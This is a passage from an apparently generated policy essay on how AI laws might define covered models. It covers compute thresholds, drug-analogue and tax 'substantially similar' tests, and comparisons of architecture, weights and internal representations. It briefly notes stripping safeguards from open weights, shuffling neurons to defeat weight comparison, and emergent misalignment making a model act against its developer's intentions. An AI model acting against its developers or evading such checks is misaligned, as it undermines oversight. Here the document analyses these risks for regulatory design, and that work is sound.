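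In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting everything a developer spends on a project, including discarded training runs and any teacher model. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million without counting the stronger model that helped train it. The Frontier Model Forum's guidelines would leave out discarded branches, which Casper and colleagues consider a loophole. They want developers to file itemized reports that an auditor can check, with estimates where exact figures don't exist. They would exclude work that only reduces risks, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that no developer skips it to stay under the threshold.

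Casper and colleagues would also exempt free, openly available models and data, because developers often can't find out how much compute went into them. If L's weights are open and someone makes C by downloading them and removing the safeguards, this rule counts almost no compute for C, while the state laws would count all of L's training. Casper and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest that regulators may want a special rule for models that start from one already above the threshold. They would also count a resource that the same developer released within about the previous six months, since a company could otherwise publish a half-finished model and continue training it without counting the earlier compute.

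In cases like C, the EU looks at whether the company that modified the model is responsible for it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that company takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for L is about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A 15% rule would lower the threshold to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Removing L's safeguards takes far less compute than that, so C's maker would not take on a provider's duties under either rule.

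### Who can move the threshold, and in which direction

Counting rules can't fix efficiency gains, so someone has to keep updating the threshold. The FRONTIER Act gives this job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must review the thresholds at least every two years but may only raise them. In setting the level, the official must consider both hardware and algorithmic efficiency. Cheaper hardware lets more developers reach 10^26 FLOP, which is a reason to raise the threshold, but better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. At Ho's best guess, the compute needed for a given ability would fall a hundredfold between two reviews, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold in response.

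One argument for the one-way rule is that developers below the threshold know that only Congress, not a regulator, can extend the law to them. The bill would also limit what states can do in the meantime. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, states could not impose new duties on developers for transparency, auditing or incident reporting about catastrophic risk from frontier models. If Congress was slow to lower the threshold, California couldn't impose those duties on developers below it.

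California's annual review can recommend a change in either direction, but the legislature has to act on it. The European Commission has more power. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, it must raise or lower the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The July 2026 version of the article still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, even though LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that a review was among the year's priorities. Bertuzzi adds that experts and EU governments had asked for an update.

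Casper and colleagues recommend revisiting thresholds every three or six months. That would track the technology better, but training a large model takes months of planning, and the rules could change partway through. This harms the developer only when a threshold is lowered, which can bring in a project that was outside the law when it began. A power to lower thresholds therefore needs a notice period or an exemption for runs already under way.

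### More models above the threshold

Most of the pressure on legislators is to raise the threshold. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found that about 20 models exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and none was known to exceed 10^26. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 and could not rule out another 22. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

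The first known model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above that line by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80. For 2030, the median is 235, with scenarios of 61 and 528. These projections count new training runs and leave out variants fine-tuned from the same base model, so a law that treated each variant as a separate model would cover more.

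Outsiders often can't tell which models exceed a compute threshold. Many developers don't publish their training compute, and when Epoch AI infers it from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimates that Claude Opus 4 was trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the model may or may not have passed the American threshold. Developers know how much compute they used, so this is mainly a problem for enforcement.

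The raw counts overstate the burden, because these laws reserve most of their duties for large companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large frontier developer has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The strictest duties begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Casper and colleagues would instead make cost a separate trigger alongside compute, so that an expensive project could be covered even if it used little compute.

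### The five models under a well-counted threshold

Suppose the law keeps its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and counts all stages of training, discarded runs, synthetic data and the training of any teacher or starting model, open or not. D, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, is still excluded, as it should be. C is covered because its total includes L's full 2 × 10^26 FLOP, although the law still needs a rule that makes C's maker responsible for it.

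B is also covered, but only if the regulator can show that B's developer trained it on L's answers. The rule then depends on whether B was derived from L, rather than simply on how much compute B itself used.

A is not covered. Its developer used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, reported its compute accurately and did not copy another model. The EU's threshold would cover A today, but by Ho's best guess, a developer could build a model with the same ability a year later using 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold too. E is not covered either. It needed little compute because it is strong in only one area, and nothing in its training record shows that it can find software flaws as well as L can.

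## Substantial similarity in drug law and tax law

A and E fall below the threshold when their training compute is counted honestly, so a law that covers them has to compare one model with another. US drug law and tax law already make this kind of comparison, and both use the words "substantially similar". Under drug law, a person who sells a molecule substantially similar to an illegal drug can go to prison. Under tax law, a taxpayer has to report a financial transaction that is substantially similar to a listed one.

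### Altered molecules and the Analogue Act

The Controlled Substances Act regulates drugs by listing them in five *schedules*. Schedule I has the strictest rules and is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Congress and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can both add drugs, but a list of named molecules is easy to get around. By 1985 underground chemists were making small changes to the molecules of listed drugs and selling the results, which stayed legal until Congress or the DEA listed them too. *Ending the Creation of “Legal” Synthetic Drugs* (Brisson, 2020) describes chemists doing the same decades later, watching which molecules the government schedules and quickly altering the structure again.

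Congress tried to end this chase with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986, or Analogue Act. Courts must treat an *analogue* of a listed drug as a Schedule I drug if the defendant intended people to consume it. The definition, which FindLaw reproduces in its copy of a later Supreme Court opinion, has three clauses:

- The structure clause requires a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II.
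- The effect clause requires the substance to act on the central nervous system as a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogen, with an effect "substantially similar to or greater than" that of such a drug.
- The representation clause applies when a particular person claims or intends that the substance will have such an effect.

Congress was careless about how the clauses fit together. The House bill had an "and" after the structure clause, but the final act dropped it and kept an "or" before the last clause. On a literal reading, any one of the three is enough. Prosecutors argued for that reading in the US District Court for the District of Colorado's *United States v. Forbes* (1992), and Judge Babcock rejected it. He pointed out that concentrated caffeine would be an analogue because of its effect, and powdered sugar would be one if a seller passed it off as cocaine. He therefore required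 similar structure in every case:

analogue = similar structure AND (similar effect OR claimed effect)

This is now the usual reading. *United States v. Roberts*, a 2004 appeals decision available on OpenJurist, lists rulings from the Third and Eighth Circuits that adopted it.

### United States v. Forbes

Damon Forbes and his co-defendants were charged with distributing alphaethyltryptamine, or AET. The drug company Upjohn developed AET and marketed it in 1960 as an antidepressant, then withdrew it after it proved toxic to some patients. AET was not a scheduled drug, and anyone could buy it from two chemical manufacturers. The defendants had allegedly ordered it by mail from one of these manufacturers. Prosecutors said AET was an analogue of two Schedule I hallucinogens, DMT and DET.

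The DEA's own chemists disagreed about whether AET was substantially similar to DMT and DET. Frank Sapienza testified that it was, because all three belong to the tryptamine family and have some hallucinogenic and stimulant activity. Roger Ely testified that it was not, because their amine groups differ. The nitrogen atom in this group bonds to one carbon atom in AET (a primary amine) and to three in DMT and DET (a tertiary amine). Two pharmacologists from the University of Colorado agreed with Ely about the structure and added that AET acts on the nervous system by a different mechanism. Sapienza himself concluded that reputable scientists disagreed even about which method to use.

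Forbes also had unusually good reason to think that AET was legal. After police arrested him in 1990 for selling it, a federal prosecutor declined to bring charges, partly because of Ely's report, and Forbes obtained a copy. Two years later, the prosecutor's office indicted him for the same conduct.

Judge Babcock dismissed the case. The US Constitution requires a criminal law to give fair warning of what it forbids and to give officials standards that prevent arbitrary enforcement. He found that the definition, as applied to AET, did neither. A seller couldn't have worked out in advance whether AET was an analogue, and the only things that had changed between 1990 and 1992 were the prosecutors and the chemist they chose. He also considered that the defendants had sold an old drug that nobody had designed to evade a schedule, so they were not the underground chemists Congress had in mind.

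The *Forbes* ruling is narrow. Judge Babcock accepted that "substantially similar" can be clear enough in other cases, and higher courts have generally upheld the act. One federal appeals court rejected a vagueness argument that relied on *Forbes* (decision reproduced by Justia). In *United States v. Klecker* (2002), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia gave the reason most such challenges fail. Courts judge vagueness on the facts of the case, and a person whose conduct the law clearly covers can't complain that it is unclear for someone else. *Forbes* therefore matters most in hard cases, where a defendant can show that qualified people disagree about whether substances are substantially similar.

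### What a seller has to know

Judge Babcock also relied on the fact that the definition doesn't require a seller to know that a substance is similar to a listed drug. The Supreme Court considered what a seller must know in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden supplied a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, with "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine and methamphetamine. He charged the store's owner $15 a gram, and she resold them for $30 to $70. He compared the powders to cocaine and crystal meth, but often labeled them as "not for human consumption" or as not containing certain listed drugs or their analogues.

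The trial judge told the jury that McFadden was guilty if he knowingly distributed a substance with effects similar to those of a controlled drug and meant people to consume it. The jury convicted him on all nine counts. According to FindLaw, the Supreme Court found this instruction inadequate because the government must also prove that a defendant knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. The government can show either that he knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know what it was, or that he knew the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Analogue Act. Justice Thomas compared the second kind of defendant to someone who knows he is selling heroin but doesn't know that heroin is illegal. The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the faulty instruction had affected the verdict.

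Thomas added that a knowledge requirement reduces concerns about vagueness, which weakens one of the grounds for *Forbes*. But the comparison with heroin doesn't fit a case like AET very well, because a laboratory can establish that a powder is heroin, while deciding whether two structures are "substantially" similar takes judgment. A seller can't know the answer if the DEA's own chemists reach opposite conclusions. The knowledge requirement protects people who don't know what they are selling, but it does much less for a careful seller who knows which molecule it is and wants to know if it is legal.

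Chief Justice Roberts, who agreed with the result, thought that knowing a drug's identity should not be enough, because someone may know exactly what a drug is without knowing its legal status. He gave the example of dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, two cough suppressants that people also use recreationally, of which only hydrocodone is a controlled substance.

### Why chemists can use structure as evidence

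The Analogue Act can refer to chemical structure because a molecule has an exact one. A chemist can specify which atoms the molecule contains, how they are bonded and how they are arranged in space. Two laboratories that analyze the same pure sample should draw the same diagram, regardless of their views on the law.

A molecule's structure is also evidence of its effect. Many drugs work by fitting into receptors, which are proteins on the surface of cells, and whether a molecule fits depends on its shape and on where its electric charges lie. Molecules with similar shapes therefore often have similar effects. Experts for both sides in *Forbes* accepted this, and agreed that similar effects are also some evidence of similar structure.

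Chemists can also put a number on similarity. A common method is to draw up a list of structural features, note which of them each molecule has, and calculate the *Tanimoto coefficient*:

T = c / (a + b − c)

Here a is the number of features in the first molecule, b the number in the second, and c the number they share. The coefficient is the number of shared features divided by the number of features found in at least one of the molecules. It runs from 0, for molecules with nothing in common, to 1, for molecules with the same features. AET and DMT, the two molecules from *Forbes*, are a good example because they consist of the same atoms (12 carbon, 16 hydrogen and 2 nitrogen) in different arrangements.

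| Feature | AET | DMT |
|---|---|---|
| Indole ring system (two joined rings, one containing a nitrogen) | Yes | Yes |
| Two-carbon chain from the rings to a second nitrogen | Yes | Yes |
| Side branch on that chain | Yes | No |
| Second nitrogen bonded to one carbon | Yes | No |
| Second nitrogen bonded to three carbons | No | Yes |
| Methyl groups on the second nitrogen | No | Yes |

The molecules have four features each and share two, so T = 2 / (4 + 4 − 2), or 0.33. If another chemist describes the ring system in more detail, the single row for it might become four: a benzene ring, a five-sided ring, the nitrogen in that ring and the join between the rings. The molecules then have seven features each and share five, so T = 5 / (7 + 7 − 5), or 0.56. The score for the same two molecules rises because the longer list gives more weight to the part they have in common, as Sapienza did. Ely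 gave more weight to the nitrogen where the molecules differ.

Software for measuring the similarity of molecules uses fixed lists of hundreds or thousands of features, so anyone who runs the same program gets the same score. A statute could name a program and a minimum score, and sellers could check a molecule before selling it. But the score would depend on which program the drafters picked, and nothing in chemistry determines how high a score counts as "substantial".

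Two drugs with a high similarity score can also have very different effects. Chemists use the term *activity cliff* for a small change in structure that causes a large change in effect. Carfentanil is fentanyl with one small group of atoms added, and it is about 100 times as potent. Dextromethorphan, the uncontrolled drug in Roberts's quiz, is the mirror image of levomethorphan, an opioid in Schedule II. The two molecules have the same atoms and bonds, so a feature list that doesn't distinguish mirror images gives them a perfect score of 1. The effect clause lets a court tell them apart.

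It can also be hard to tell which molecule an effect belongs to. According to a trial judge whose order the Eleventh Circuit quoted, the industrial chemical GBL has no effect on the body by itself, but the body quickly converts it into the controlled drug GHB. The judge reasoned that nobody would swallow GBL except to get GHB, and refused to dismiss the charges. A test based on effects has to specify whether it applies to the substance as sold or to what the substance becomes in use.

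### Defining a whole class in advance

Analogue prosecutions require juries to decide questions of chemistry after hearing experts contradict each other, which is one reason Brisson wants to replace the act. The government now controls variants of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, as a class instead. On February 6, 2018, the DEA temporarily placed "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I. Congress extended the order several times and made it permanent on July 16, 2025, with the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), known as the HALT Fentanyl Act.

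The class definition doesn't contain the word "similar". It starts from the fentanyl molecule, which has a six-sided ring in the middle. A short chain that ends in a benzene ring hangs from one side. On the other side is a nitrogen that carries a second benzene ring and a small *acyl* group (a carbon chain attached through a carbon with a double bond to oxygen). A substance belongs to the class if it differs from fentanyl by one or more of five changes:

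1. any other single ring in place of the benzene ring at the end of the chain
2. an extra group from a list of eight kinds, attached to the chain or its ring
3. an extra group from a list of ten kinds, attached to the middle ring
4. another single ring of the aromatic type (the type benzene belongs to) in place of the second benzene ring
5. another acyl group in place of the original one

A chemist can check a new molecule against these five items using a diagram of the molecule. Two DEA chemists should reach the same answer, and a seller can get that answer before selling anything. To help people apply the definition, the Attorney General may publish a list of substances that fit it, but a substance that fits is illegal even if it isn't on the list.

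The class is very large because a molecule can combine several changes. With only five alternatives for each of the five changes, there are 6^5 − 1, or 7,775, possible molecules. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) says the class contains thousands of substances, and notes that nobody knows the effects, potential for abuse or medical value of many of them. This lack of knowledge appears to have kept the DEA from listing the class permanently by regulation and left the job to Congress.

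The HALT Fentanyl Act has a clear rule because Congress dropped the effect test. Under the Analogue Act, a prosecutor has to show what a substance does or what the seller claimed it does. The HALT Fentanyl Act defines its class by chemical structure alone, so the class may include molecules with no effect at all. The Congressional Research Service reports this objection and the opposite one, that the class leaves out dangerous opioids that are unrelated to fentanyl or that involve a change other than the five listed. For example, the class excludes the nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids with a different ring system at their core, regardless of their strength.

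Members of Congress have proposed remedies for both problems. A 2019 bill would have defined a class by effect, covering any substance that activates the receptor through which morphine works. Other bills would have created a fast procedure for removing members of the fentanyl class that turned out to be harmless. The HALT Fentanyl Act includes neither, though it protects existing research. If the government adds a substance to Schedule I while a scientist registered for Schedule I research is studying it, the scientist has 90 days to apply for permission and can continue the research in the meantime.

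### Listed transactions in tax law

Tax advisers alter transactions much as underground chemists alter molecules, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has its own list to stop them. A *listed transaction* is one that is the same as, or substantially similar to, a type of transaction that the IRS has identified as tax avoidance. Taxpayers who take part in one must describe it on a form attached to their tax return.

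The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirement of statement disclosing participation in certain transactions by taxpayers* (2013) defines "substantially similar" in a way that can be set beside the Analogue Act's test:

similar transaction = similar expected tax result AND (similar facts OR similar strategy)

Under drug law, an analogue must resemble a listed drug in structure, but a seller's claim that it has a similar effect can substitute for the effect itself. Tax law requires a similar transaction to aim at a similar tax result, though its facts can differ from those of the listed transaction if the strategy is the same.

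One of the regulation's examples shows how much this covers. The IRS had listed a scheme in which a taxpayer buys some options, sells others that nearly cancel them out, and transfers both to a partnership. Suppose the first set costs $1 million and the second brings in $990,000. The taxpayer has spent only $10,000 but counts the full $1 million as the cost of the partnership share, ignoring the obligation that came with the options sold. Selling the share for $10,000 then produces a loss of $990,000 on paper, which the taxpayer can use to reduce tax on other income. Under the regulation, a scheme that inflates the cost in this way using short sales, futures or any other offsetting obligation instead of options is the same as the listed one or substantially similar to it.

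The regulation also requires officials and courts to interpret "substantially similar" broadly, in favor of disclosure. By contrast, Judge Babcock noted in *Forbes* that courts must interpret criminal statutes narrowly, in favor of the accused. The difference makes sense given the stakes. Disclosure doesn't affect whether the taxpayer's treatment of the transaction is correct, so a taxpayer who reports a legitimate deal keeps the tax benefits and loses some time and money on paperwork.

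Taxpayers who aren't sure whether they must disclose a transaction can file a *protective disclosure*, which meets the requirement without conceding that it applies. They can also ask the IRS for a ruling, though the duty to disclose continues while they wait. These options deal with uncertainty at the edge of the definition much more cheaply than a trial, and the defendants in *Forbes* had no comparable option.

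A listing can also apply to past transactions. In the regulation's example, a taxpayer enters into a transaction in January 2008 and reports its benefits on a return filed in April 2009. The IRS lists the transaction on May 2, 2011. If the IRS can still reassess the 2008 tax, the taxpayer has 90 days to disclose the transaction. A reporting rule can cover past transactions in this way, as a criminal law could not, because it only requires the taxpayer to act after the listing.

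Besides transactions similar to listed ones, the IRS requires taxpayers to report some transactions because of fixed features that anyone can check. For example, a corporation has to disclose a loss of at least $10 million in a single year, and any transaction for which it paid an adviser at least $250,000 under a promise of confidentiality. The regulation also has a category called *transactions of interest*, which works like the list but covers types of transaction that the IRS only suspects of being used for tax avoidance.

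### Mann Construction and the fight over listing

The most damaging lawsuits against this system have challenged how the IRS added transactions to the list, not what "substantially similar" means. For years the IRS added them just by publishing a notice. A 2007 notice listed certain employee-benefit plans that hold life insurance policies with an investment account. Mann Construction, a Michigan contractor, had a trust that paid premiums on such a policy for its two owners. In 2019 the IRS decided that the arrangement matched the notice and fined the company $10,000 and the owners $8,642 and $7,794 for not disclosing it.

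They sued, and in March 2022 the Sixth Circuit ruled for them in *Mann Construction v. United States*. Tax Notes' *Sixth Circuit Holds IRS Didn’t Comply With APA in Issuing Notice* (2022) contains the opinion. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that makes a rule with the force of law must usually publish a proposal, let the public comment and consider the comments. It can skip these steps if it is only explaining what an existing law means. Chief Judge Sutton found that the notice did more than explain the law, because it gave taxpayers a new duty to report these plans, with fines and possible criminal penalties if they didn't.

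The IRS also argued that Congress had exempted it from seeking public comment, because the penalty statute refers to IRS regulations that let it list transactions by notice. Sutton replied that the statute covers which transactions people must report, not the procedure for listing them, and that Congress has to be clear when it exempts an agency. The court stopped there, without deciding whether the Mann plan was similar to the listed type.

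Courts soon set aside other notices for the same reason. In November 2022 the Tax Court set aside a notice that listed certain deals in conservation easements (agreements not to develop land, which can earn a tax deduction). According to Federal Tax Procedure's *Tax Court in Reviewed Opinion Invalidates Notice Identifying Reportable Transactions* (2022), the ruling also barred the extra penalties that depended on the notice. Invalidating a listing also ends every duty based on similarity to it, however well the similarity clause is written.

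The IRS then went through the full procedure for *microcaptives*, small insurance companies that usually belong to the owners of the businesses they insure. The business deducts its premiums, and the insurer pays no tax on them up to a limit. If the insurer rarely pays a claim, the arrangement can be a way to avoid tax. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *District court upholds final microcaptive reporting regulations*, the IRS first required disclosure by notice in 2016. The Supreme Court let an adviser, CIC Services, challenge that notice in 2021, and a federal court in Tennessee struck it down in 2022. The IRS proposed regulations in 2023, received more than 100 comments and published the final version in January 2025.

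The new regulations replaced a general description with numerical tests. A microcaptive is a listed transaction if it meets all three of these conditions. The insured business, its owners or related parties must hold at least 20% of it. It must have passed money back to them in a form that escapes tax, such as a loan. Its claims and related expenses over ten years must come to less than 30% of premiums net of policyholder dividends. A microcaptive is a transaction of interest if it meets the ownership condition and either the financing condition or a looser claims condition with a 60% limit. For example, suppose an insurer wholly owned by its customer collects $1 million in premiums over ten years and pays out $250,000 in claims. It is listed if it also lent money back to the customer. If it pays out $500,000 and lends nothing, it is only a transaction of interest.

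Courts have disagreed about whether this is enough. In March 2026 the Tennessee court upheld both rules, holding that the tests could be over-inclusive without being arbitrary because the IRS had explained how each one helps it find abuse. On April 15 Judge Lee Rosenthal in Texas upheld the rule on transactions of interest but struck down the listing rule. She reasoned that, under the statute, a reportable transaction needs only a "potential" for tax avoidance, while a listed one must resemble something the IRS has identified as "a tax avoidance transaction". According to Federal Tax Procedure's *District Court Invalides and Vacates Listed Transaction Reporting Regulation* (2026), she seems to have taken this to mean that more than half of the transactions that meet the tests must be abusive, and found that the IRS had not shown it.

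Jack Townsend, who writes the blog, respects the opinion but doesn't see where "more than half" comes from, and doubts that the IRS could ever support such a figure. His criticism is fair, because the IRS mostly examines arrangements it already suspects and so has little idea what share of all microcaptives are abusive. Another Texas court upheld the rule on transactions of interest later in the year (*Federal Court Upholds IRS Micro-Captive Transactions of Interest Rule*, 2026). Decisions on both sides of the split are now on appeal. *IRS Asks 6th Circ. To Uphold Revamped Microcaptive Rules* (Kostro, 2026) covers the Tennessee case, and *IRS Fights For Microcaptive Reporting Rules In 5th Circuit* (Pinner, 2026) covers the government's October request to restore the listing rule.

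### Which parts would work for AI models

A test of effect applies most directly to AI models. A model's effect is what it can do, which testers can measure without knowing how the developer built it. The Analogue Act's phrase "or greater" is worth copying, because a clause that covered only models about as capable as L would exclude clearly better ones. GBL shows why the timing of the test matters. A model can do poorly at release and match L after a little cheap fine-tuning, so the clause has to specify whether testers may fine-tune a model before testing it.

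Using the tax rule's word "expected" would give developers earlier notice than testing the finished model. A company that plans to spend heavily on training usually forecasts the result before training starts, so if A's developer set out to match L, the clause could apply from that point. But developers are sometimes surprised by what their models can do, whereas a taxpayer can calculate a tax result almost exactly. A developer that honestly expected its model to be less capable than L, and was wrong, would need a second chance to report. The 90-day rule for late listings is a reasonable template for that.

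*McFadden* suggests that if the law penalizes only developers who know that their model matches L, a developer can protect itself by not testing for a match. The tax regulation partly avoids this problem by also covering some taxpayers who have "reason to know" that their benefits derive from a listed transaction. An AI clause could do the same, or require developers to test.

How precise the clause has to be depends on what it requires of developers. If similarity to L only requires a developer to report a model and its test results, a broad definition does limited harm, and a developer in doubt can file a protective report. The number of reports should be manageable, since Epoch AI's median projection for 2030 is 235 notable models above 10^26 FLOP, and a clause that doubled that number would still produce fewer than 500 reports. If similarity bars the developer from releasing the model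 without a license, the arguments from *Forbes* are much stronger.

The tax cases also have lessons for writing the list of reference models. An agency that lists models under a general rulemaking power may have to propose each listing and wait for comments, as the IRS now does. The microcaptive regulations took about two years from proposal to final version, long enough for several generations of AI models to appear. Congress can avoid this delay by clearly providing a faster procedure in the statute. It should also word the standard for listing carefully, because an agency can show that a model has the potential to cause a catastrophe much more easily than it can show that the model is catastrophic.

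Class definitions would work for models made by altering L. The HALT Fentanyl Act lists chemical changes to fentanyl, and a statute could list changes to L in the same way: removing safeguards, storing the weights less precisely, pruning parameters, or fine-tuning with less than a stated share of L's compute. Anyone who made one of these changes would know it, so C's maker would have clear notice. The definition would not cover A, because A's developer built it from scratch. A would fall outside the class despite being as capable as L, just as nitazenes fall outside the fentanyl class despite being as potent as fentanyl.

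The structure clause is the hardest part to transfer. In drug law, it excludes coffee and makes it possible to predict a new molecule's effects before anyone takes it. AI laws already exclude an ordinary program that finds software flaws, however well it works, because they apply only to AI models. To predict a new model's abilities, they would need a description of a neural network that is as exact as a molecular diagram and about as informative about effects. Architecture is exact enough, but it is a poor guide to ability, as D shows. A clause that copied the Analogue Act and treated architecture as structure would exclude D because it is weak, and might exclude A because of its design.

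## Similar architecture, weights and internal representations

A drafter who refers to the structure of a neural network could mean its architecture, its weights or its *internal representations*, which are the numbers it computes while turning a prompt into an answer. An examiner with enough access can compare two models on any of these, but each comparison can make models with very different capabilities look alike or equally capable models look different.

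### One design, many models

Developers who release their models' weights also reveal the architecture, so anyone can compare designs. Raschka (2025), in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, finds that models from 2024 and 2025 are surprisingly close in structure to GPT-2, from 2019. Some are nearly identical to each other. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has basically the same design, enlarged to a trillion parameters. The architecture of Mistral 3 Large, from the French company Mistral, differs from DeepSeek V3's only in having half as many experts, each twice as big, and an added component for images. Raschka thinks Mistral probably trained it from scratch, because it has its own *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens. If DeepSeek V3 were a listed model, a clause based on architecture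 would cover all three models.

Newer designs vary more. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, GLM-5.4, from November 2026, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice for every token. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano uses *attention*, the transformer's method of relating each token to earlier ones, in only 6 of its 52 layers.

A developer can also change the architecture of a model it has already trained. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further and replacing the attention mechanism in 24 of its 93 layers, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. A strict test of architecture would therefore treat K3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 as different. A test loose enough to match them would also match Mistral 3 Large with DeepSeek V3, which probably have no weights in common.

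Journalists drew the wrong conclusion from a shared architecture in 2023. The Chinese start-up 01.AI released Yi-34B, which had the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 but different names for two of its *tensors* (blocks of weights). A user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face asked the company to restore the usual names so that software written for Llama would run Yi. According to TechNode (2023), a 01.AI representative replied that the team had renamed the tensors for experiments and forgotten to change the names back. Several outlets accused 01.AI of hiding where its model came from, and in February 2024 the New York Times wrote that the company had built on Meta's technology.

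EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its own open models, called this a misreading. The features that distinguish Llama 2 from the original 2017 transformer all came from outside Meta, most from Google and one from researchers at Zhuiyi, a Chinese company. 01.AI built its own training system and assembled its own English and Chinese training data, and Meta had published too little about its data for 01.AI to copy it. EleutherAI considers training data the main reason language models differ.

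Further training can also give a model new abilities without changing its architecture. Cisco's Antares 1B, which Raschka describes in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, started as IBM's small Granite 4.0 model. Cisco kept the architecture and trained the model to find security flaws in software. Antares is a real model of roughly the same kind as E, and comparing architectures can't distinguish it from the original IBM model.

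An architecture clause covers D even though D is weak, and it would also cover an untrained model with L's architecture and random weights. It covers A if A's developer borrowed L's design, but not if the developer got the same test results using a design with repeated layers. Coverage therefore depends on a choice that may have little to do with ability, and a developer that wanted to stay outside the law would choose the design with repeated layers.

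### The same network with different weights

Comparing weights looks more promising, because the weights contain what the model has learned. But many different lists of weights produce exactly the same behavior. Take a tiny network with one input, x, two *hidden neurons* (units between the input and the output) and one output, y:

h₁ = max(0, 2x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = 3h₁ + 5h₂

An input of 1 gives h₁ = 2, h₂ = 0 and y = 6. An input of −1 gives h₁ = 0, h₂ = 1 and y = 5. The network's weights, in order, are 2, −1, 3 and 5. Swapping the two neurons, along with their connections, changes the list to −1, 2, 5 and 3. Every position now holds a different number, but the output is the same for every input because the network adds the same two terms in the opposite order.

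The number of ways to order the 2,048 hidden neurons in each DeepSeek V3 expert has almost 5,900 digits. Two developers who train the same architecture from different random starting points have no reason to end up with the same order. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) describes this as a lack of any natural correspondence between the hidden neurons of different networks. Comparing A's weights with L's one by one would therefore not show whether the two models behave alike, even if they shared an architecture. Someone who stole L could also shuffle its neurons to defeat a simple comparison, though an examiner could try to match the neurons up first.

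### Small changes with large effects

Conversely, two models with nearly the same weights can behave very differently. Suppose the tiny network refuses a request whenever y is at least 6. Lowering the weight of 3 to 2.9 reduces y from 6 to 5.8 when x is 1, so the network now complies with a request it used to refuse. It still refuses when x is 2, because y is 11.6. A common way to measure the distance between two lists of weights is to add up the squared differences and take the square root. By that measure, this edit moved the weights by 0.1, far less than the 5.1 from swapping the neurons, which didn't change the network's output.

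Developers often make such changes to large models with an *adapter*, a small separate set of numbers that adjusts an existing model's weights. BTL-3 is an adapter that turns the open model Qwen3.6-27B into a better coding agent, and Raschka calls its benchmark performance really strong. Its file is 934 megabytes. At two bytes per number, that is about 467 million numbers, equal to 1.7% of the 27 billion in the original model.

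Fine-tuning can also change behavior that the developer didn't intend to change. In *emergent misalignment*, training on one narrow task makes a model act against its developer's intentions on questions far from that task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied why this affects a broad range of questions, but some much more than others. They varied the learning schedule for one such task, but found no strong run that learned the task equally well and had better alignment scores on the broader questions.

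Zhang and colleagues also recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers its neurons produce in response to a prompt, before and after fine-tuning. The activations shifted in fairly similar ways on the training and evaluation prompts, which suggests that the training made one internal change that affects both, rather than a separate change for each. The activations from before fine-tuning also helped predict which questions would go wrong, so the effect depends on the original model as well as the new data.

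Models with similar weights can therefore behave differently, much as molecules with similar shapes can have different effects at an activity cliff. A clause covering every model whose weights are close to L's would rightly cover C. But C's weights are close to L's because C is made from L, and that closeness doesn't establish what C will do.

### Comparing internal representations

Researchers can avoid the problem of neuron order by comparing how two models process the same prompts. They choose a layer in each model, run a set of prompts through both models and record the activations. Individual neurons don't correspond between the models, and the layers may be different sizes, so the researchers compare which prompts produce similar activations in each model. For example, if one model produces similar activations for two questions about chess and very different ones for a question about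 cooking, they check whether the other model does too.

The standard measure is linear *centered kernel alignment*, or CKA:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X is a table of the first model's activations, with a row for each prompt, a column for each neuron, and each column's average subtracted. Y is the same table for the second model. The superscript T means swapping a table's rows and columns so that the two tables can be multiplied, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA geometrically, using a table for each model of how similar its activations are for every pair of prompts. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables, and it runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect alignment.

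Reordering neurons doesn't affect CKA, so the tiny network and its swapped copy score 1, but rescaling a neuron does affect it. If the original network's weight of −1 is changed to −10 and its weight of 5 to 0.5, the second neuron's activations become ten times as large but their output weight is a tenth as large, so y is the same for every input. On inputs of −2, −1, 1 and 2, the CKA between the two versions is 2,922.5 / (13.0 × 282.5), or 0.80. Under a rule that required a score of 0.9, two networks that always give the same answer would count as different.

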